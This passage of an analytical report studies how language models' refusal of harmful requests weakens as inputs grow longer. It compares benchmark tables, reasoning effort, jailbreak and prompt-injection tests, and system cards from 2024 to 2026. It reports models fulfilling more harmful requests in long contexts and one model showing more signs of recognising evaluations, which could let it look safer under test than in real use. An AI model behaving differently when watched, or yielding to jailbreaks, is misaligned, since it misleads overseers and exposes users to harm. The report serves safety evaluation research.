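The long version of the data did best in both models, which supports the mismatch explanation. But the short version produced more than 60% of that improvement (7.2 of 11.3 points in Llama and 7.6 of 12.2 in Qwen), so safe behaviour learned on short inputs transferred quite well to long ones when the questions were similar. With about 1,000 questions, the remaining difference of 4 to 5 points is probably larger than chance would produce, but not by much.

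The long documents may also have improved the training for reasons other than length. On a test of short prompts designed to get past refusals, Llama scored 34% after training on the long version and 14% after training on the short one, while Qwen scored 36% and 15%. If mismatched length were the only problem, the short version should have done at least as well on these prompts. Removing the documents probably left some questions and answers referring to missing text, which would make them worse training examples at any length.

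Adding general long-context data to the safety data seems to have made Llama safer and Qwen slightly less safe. When trained on the long safety data alone, Llama scored 50.6%, about the same as with the short safety data plus general data. Qwen scored 66.5%, better than with any of the mixtures.

The benchmark also does not show a steady decline with length that training could repair. Without extra training, Llama scored 43% at a setting of 32,000 tokens and 49% at 128,000, while Qwen fell from 51% to 50%. Training on the long safety data alone, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, raised Qwen's score by 15 points at both settings. It raised Llama's by 7 points at 32,000 tokens but by only 1 at 128,000. The researchers appear to have cut text that exceeded each setting, and the questions average about 42,000 tokens, so many of the inputs at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens may have been identical.

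A fuller test would also train a model on a harmless skill using only short examples. If the model lost as much of that skill as it did of refusal on long inputs, the problem would be training on short examples in general. Safety would then decline faster in practice only because developers give it less long-context training.

### Too little reasoning to judge

Fu and colleagues suggest that working out an implied aim and recognising it as harmful "may compete for a limited reasoning budget". Greater reasoning effort made gpt-oss-120b safer, especially on long inputs. At low effort, the model was generally less safe when the aim took more inference to work out, and extra effort helped most in those cases. These results fit the idea that understanding the input can leave too little reasoning for judging it.

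But the effort setting may also affect how often a model corrects itself and whether it recalls its safety policy. Without the harmless control at each setting, we can't rule out that low effort damaged understanding as well as judgement. Fu and colleagues describe their analysis of the written reasoning as observational.

If handling long contexts and making harder inferences compete for the same reasoning capacity, harder inferences should reduce safety more as context grows. This happened in the two gpt-oss models. In gpt-oss-20b, the hardest version of the task was 5 points less safe than the easiest with no filler, and 13 points less safe at 64,000 tokens. Across all 15 models, though, the gap shrank from 8 points to 5. Competition for reasoning capacity may therefore be a weakness of some models rather than a general explanation.

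More reasoning can also coincide with less safety. In a pilot test by Zhao and colleagues, the model s1-32B complied with 27% of 100 harmful requests when it reasoned minimally and 80% when it reasoned at length. The instructions also differed between conditions, so length may not be the only cause. The two results are compatible if safety depends on how much of the reasoning concerns the request's purpose, and other reasoning only adds to the context.

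A limit on how much a model can think would affect harmless tasks too. *Reasoning on Multiple Needles In A Haystack* (2025) suggests that longer inputs can shorten a model's thinking, and gives this as one reason for lower accuracy on ordinary questions. If agents judge whether a request is harmful only late in the process, that may explain why Hadeliya and colleagues saw more refusals after the agents had started work.

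### Is judging harm just another long-context task?

On the rival view, judging harm in a long input is no more fragile than any other task of equal difficulty. Dilution and limited reasoning fit this view because neither is specific to safety. Safety would be more fragile only if developers had trained it less than other abilities on long inputs, or if the link between recognising harm and refusing were unusually weak.

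Models can also miss harmless information in a long text. Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Haystack*, gave seven models ordinary questions, a passage containing the answer and roughly 20,000 tokens of distracting documents. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 96% of biomedical questions correctly when given only the passage. With the distracting documents added, it answered 48% correctly when the passage was short and 73% when it was longer. The 48-point drop with the short passage is about as large as the guardrails' average loss.

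Like the guardrails, the models were sensitive to position. Gemini scored 94% with the short passage at the start but 33% with it near the end. Bianchi and colleagues did not control the passage's share of the input, and their longer passages added supporting material as well as words, so the results can't isolate the effect of dilution. They do show that a model can lose half its accuracy without any special weakness around harm.

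Du and colleagues' results on harmless tasks offer another parallel. Their models could reproduce the facts in a long input and still answer the question wrongly. Similarly, a model might identify a harmful aim and still misjudge it.

Ordinary weakness could even produce a safety gap by itself. To fulfil a harmful request, a model has to understand it. To refuse on safety grounds, it has to understand the request and then recognise the harm. Let *a* be the chance that it understands, and *j* the chance that it recognises the harm once it has understood. If it refuses whatever it recognises as harmful and fulfils everything else that it understands, then:

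refusals on safety grounds = *a* × *j*

harmful requests fulfilled = *a* × (1 − *j*)

Suppose that as the input grows, a model's chance of understanding a request falls from 95% to 80%, and so does its chance of recognising harm in a request it has understood. Ability falls by 15 points, but refusals of harmful requests fall by 26, from 90% to 64%, because refusing requires both understanding the request and recognising the harm. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rises from 5% to 16%. Refusals fall further than ability even though recognising harm is no more fragile than understanding.

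A loss of understanding may not explain all of Fu and colleagues' results. In gpt-oss-20b, understanding of harmless aims stayed near 100% while safety fell by up to 46 points. If the model understood harmful aims equally well, some step after understanding must have weakened. But judging harm may well have been harder than the harmless control task, which was very easy, so a loss of understanding could still explain the drop.

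Researchers could settle the question by giving a model the same long input in three separate runs. In the first, the model would respond as usual. In the second, it would judge whether the aim implied by the input was harmful. In the third, it would make an equally difficult judgement unrelated to harm, such as whether the aim would require a permit. The model should have the same accuracy on both judgements for short inputs, perhaps 80%, so that accuracy has room to fall on longer ones.

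| Result as the input grows | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both judgements fall by the same amount | Judging harm is an ordinary long-context task |
| Only the harm judgement falls, or it falls faster | Recognising harm is unusually fragile, perhaps because safety training used short inputs |
| Both judgements hold, but refusals fall | The model can recognise the harm but does not act on it |

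*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, points out that refusal rates can't distinguish a model that no longer represents harm from one that still represents it but no longer uses that representation to refuse. The difference matters because the first model needs more or better safety data, while the second needs a better link between recognizing harm and refusing. The researchers tried to tell the two apart by reading a model's activations, but withdrew that part of the work because their probe wasn't reliable enough.

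Asking the model directly avoids that problem, but a question about harm also works as a reminder, and reminders made models much safer in several of the earlier experiments. A model could therefore judge the aim correctly when asked and still never consider it when answering normally.

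## Has the gap narrowed from 2024 to 2026?

Newer models are often safer than older ones at every input length, but there is little evidence that they lose less safety as the input grows. For example, a model that dropped from 90% safe on short inputs to 80% on long ones would be much safer than one that dropped from 30% to 20%, but both would lose ten points. Capability has meanwhile become less sensitive to length, so the gap between the decline in safety and the decline in capability may have widened, even in models whose safety improved.

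### One test on successive models

The best comparison comes from Fu and colleagues, who ran the same requests at the same lengths on every model. The table gives safety rates on implied requests for the nine commercial models they tested, averaged over the three implied versions. The last two columns compare no filler with 64,000 tokens, using unrounded rates.

| Model | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
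|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 27% | 34% | +1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 16% | −8 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 50% | 61% | −11 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 71% | 78% | −7 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 19% | 22% | +14 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 5% | 6% | −21 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 15% | 15% | −21 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 74% | 71% | −4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 60% | 52% | −29 | −1.4 |

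GPT-5.2 came out eight months after GPT-4.1 in 2025, and its safety rate was about 61 points higher without filler and 62 points higher at 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 was far safer with the longest inputs than GPT-4.1 was without filler. Part of this improvement may come from the safe-completion training that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, because a partial answer counts as safe here unless it fulfils the harmful aim.

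The drop in safety rate as context grows hardly changed across the three models. It was 8 points for GPT-4.1, 11 for GPT-5.1 and 7 for GPT-5.2, and chance alone could move each figure by six or seven points. The three drops are almost identical in log-odds. Relative changes show trends in opposite directions. The share of the starting safety rate that was lost fell from a third in GPT-4.1 to 8% in GPT-5.2, but the relative increase in unsafe responses rose from 10% to 44%.

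The result also depends on the longest context tested. By 16,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 had lost 4 points, GPT-5.1 had lost 22 and GPT-5.2 had lost 14, so a test that stopped there would have shown the newer models to be more sensitive to length. Both newer models regained some of the lost points by 64,000 tokens, but it is unclear why. They may have started to lose track of the implied aim, which would also raise the safety rate, but neither was tested on the harmless control.

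OpenAI's models did improve in both ways on requests stated outright. GPT-4.1 fell from 100% to 91% at 64,000 tokens, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 stayed at 100%. The difference between nine failures in 100 requests and none is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Google's Flash models, by contrast, are the clearest case in the study of a newer model losing more safety with length than its predecessor. On implied requests, Gemini 3 Flash was safer than Gemini 2.5 Flash without filler but less safe at 64,000 tokens. On stated requests, the older model's safety fell from 100% to 91%, while the newer model's fell from 100% to 55%, with 28 of those 45 points lost by 16,000 tokens.

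The two Claude models belong to the same generation, so comparing them doesn't measure progress over time. Sonnet, the larger model, was 6 points safer than Haiku without filler but 19 points less safe at 64,000 tokens. Because models in one generation can differ this much, someone comparing one model from each year could easily mistake a difference in size for a trend. The six open models don't help much either, because four come from different Chinese companies and OpenAI released the other two together.

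### How a low starting point hides the loss

GPT-4.1 started at 24%, so it could not have lost more than 24 points. Measuring losses in points therefore makes length seem to affect weak models less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 81% to 52%, a drop of about 1.4 in log-odds. The same drop in log-odds would have lowered GPT-4.1's score by only 16 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by only 6.

The measured loss also depends on the starting score because of a ceiling effect. A loss of that size lowers the score most, by about 33 points, in a model that starts at 66%, and by only about 3 points in one that starts at 99%. So as a developer makes a very unsafe model safer, the number of points it loses with longer context will tend to grow and then shrink, even if length affects every version equally.

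A model that loses ability on long inputs can look safer because it completes fewer of the harmful requests it attempts. If refusals weaken equally in two generations but only the older model loses ability, the older one can appear to become safer as context grows while the newer one becomes less safe. This may explain the odd results for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it is only a guess because neither model was tested on harmless requests as a control.

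If ability exposes lost refusals in this way, stronger models should lose more safety. Fu and colleagues list each model's rating for longer queries on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, which allows a rough check. Among the nine commercial models, those with higher ratings tended to lose more safety between no filler and 64,000 tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Among the six open models the correlation is −0.77, largely because OpenAI's two have the lowest ratings and the biggest losses. Across all 15 models it is about 0.06. The correlation among the commercial models is strong, but it is weak evidence that ability exposes lost refusals, partly because users' votes are a poor measure of accuracy at 64,000 tokens.

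### What the laboratories measure

Developers are best placed to determine whether the gap has narrowed, because they can run the same test on every model they have kept. In 2024 Anthropic published the kind of curve that would help, plotting Claude 2.0's harmful responses against the number of examples in a many-shot jailbreaking prompt. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 to resist the same attack. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, but it gave no rates.

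OpenAI is more confident in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026. The company found the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", meaning longer sequences of turns or actions. The jailbreak section covers types of risk and numbers of attempts but does not break results down by input length. None of the card's headings on safety, robustness, health, alignment or monitorability mentions a test of context length.

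The multi-turn jailbreak test is easy to mistake for one. An automated attacker adapts to the model's answers, and OpenAI plots how often the model holds out against the number of attempts. The model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it resists all *n*. If it resists each attempt with probability *p*, independently of the others, its score is:

score = *pⁿ*

A model that resists 99% of attempts scores 90% at a budget of 10 attempts and 37% at a budget of 100. The score falls because the attacker gets more tries, and it would fall the same way if every attempt began in a fresh conversation.

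OpenAI also simulates extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, with a second model playing a difficult user. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, so it counts failures in the middle of a conversation as well as at the end, but it doesn't show when they happen. A model that sends 30 safe messages and then breaks policy in two of the next ten scores 95%, the same as a model whose two failures occur at random points in the 40 messages. OpenAI could show whether safety declines during a conversation by publishing the same results by message number, which would require no new testing.

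The closest match to Fu and colleagues' implied requests is a set of conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI reports significant gains on every set. It also tested the model with a separate safeguard that gathers warning signs across conversations. This could help in long exchanges because it doesn't rely on the model detecting every sign. The gains suggest that safety on hidden aims kept improving after GPT-5.2. They don't show how results vary with conversation length, or how well the model infers harmless intentions that a user only hints at.

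### Higher scores, with exceptions

OpenAI's results are good evidence that the general level of safety rose during 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in tests of jailbreaks for hacking help, while GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. In simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software, harmful outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and data leaks fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra. When the models also had a written policy on when to ask for approval, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%.

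The comparison on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI had attacker models find prompts that worked on its earlier models, so, as it points out, those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that wasn't used to train the new model, which helps test whether the new model's defences work on unfamiliar attacks. The bias remains because that attacker also targeted the older models.

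Not every release has improved on the last. After OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI had admitted that jailbreak resistance had regressed. The regression led the company to adjust what the two new models refuse.

Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, which could distort future comparisons. Harmful instructions scattered through old novels look like a test. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, it may seem to have overcome a weakness that remains with real documents.

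### Why the scores do not form a series

OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and test data keep changing. It introduced harder safety tests when models began to score near the top of the old ones, and dropped two prompt-injection tests for the same reason. The tests differ even within the GPT-6 family. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, lists the multi-turn jailbreak test and a new mental-health benchmark, but has no heading for the fixed set of jailbreak prompts.

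A test that every new model passes is an ideal starting point for measuring the effect of context length, even if it makes sense to retire it for other purposes. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%, which leaves plenty of room to measure a decline. OpenAI could repeat the test with 100,000 and then 500,000 tokens of harmless tool output before each attack to find out whether the model remains as resistant in a long session.

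Among studies from outside the companies, Fu and colleagues' comes closest to using an unchanged safety test across model generations. It covers models from GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, to those from December 2025. It includes no GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 models.

The benchmark by Lu and colleagues, which tested mostly models from 2024, can't be used to extend that series backwards. GPT-4o mini lost 27 points on it but none on the test by Fu and colleagues. Lu and colleagues scored long inputs more strictly and used related documents, which probably explains much of the difference. Comparing 2024 models' scores from one study with 2025 models' scores from the other would show a large improvement that came from changing the test.

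Cost hardly justifies the missing data. Fu and colleagues' code is public, and their 1,200 inputs contain about 32 million tokens. Running them all at GPT-6 Astra's list price would cost around $320 before output charges. Adding the harmless control at the same size would roughly double that.

### The trend beside capability

Long-context capability does have a series of this kind, and it shows clear improvement. On the ATLAS tasks that Huang and colleagues gave to successive models, GPT-5.5 lost less than half as many points as GPT-5.2 when the range grew to one million tokens. Progress is uneven across companies. The average model lost 24.3% of its overall ATLAS score over the longer range, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5% and GLM-4.7, run without reasoning, lost 60.5%.

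ATLAS and Fu and colleagues both tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the two models showed opposite patterns. In capability, GPT-5.2 dropped from fourth to eighth place over the longer range, while Gemini 3 Flash rose from seventh to fifth because its performance declined less than that of several models above it. In safety, GPT-5.2 held up well to 64,000 tokens, while Gemini 3 Flash did not. So a model that does well on one measure as context grows may do badly on the other. These results don't measure the gap between safety and capability decline for either model, because the safety tests stop at 64,000 tokens and the capability tests are most informative beyond 128,000, so the lengths hardly overlap.

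The safety gap is the safety loss minus the capability loss, so it can grow even when both losses shrink. Suppose that over the same increase in context length, an older model loses 20 points of capability and 10 points of safety, while its successor loses 5 and 8. The gap has gone from −10 to +3.

The gap has probably widened in the leading models since 2024. Their capability losses have fallen a lot, while in the one usable series on safety, the loss is roughly constant in OpenAI's models and larger in Google's newer Flash model. This is an inference, because the capability and safety results come from different tasks and lengths, and mostly from different models, and the safety data end in December 2025. If GPT-6 Astra is as robust over longer trajectories as OpenAI believes, the gap in OpenAI's models may have started to close during 2026. A test at several fixed lengths would show whether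 it has.
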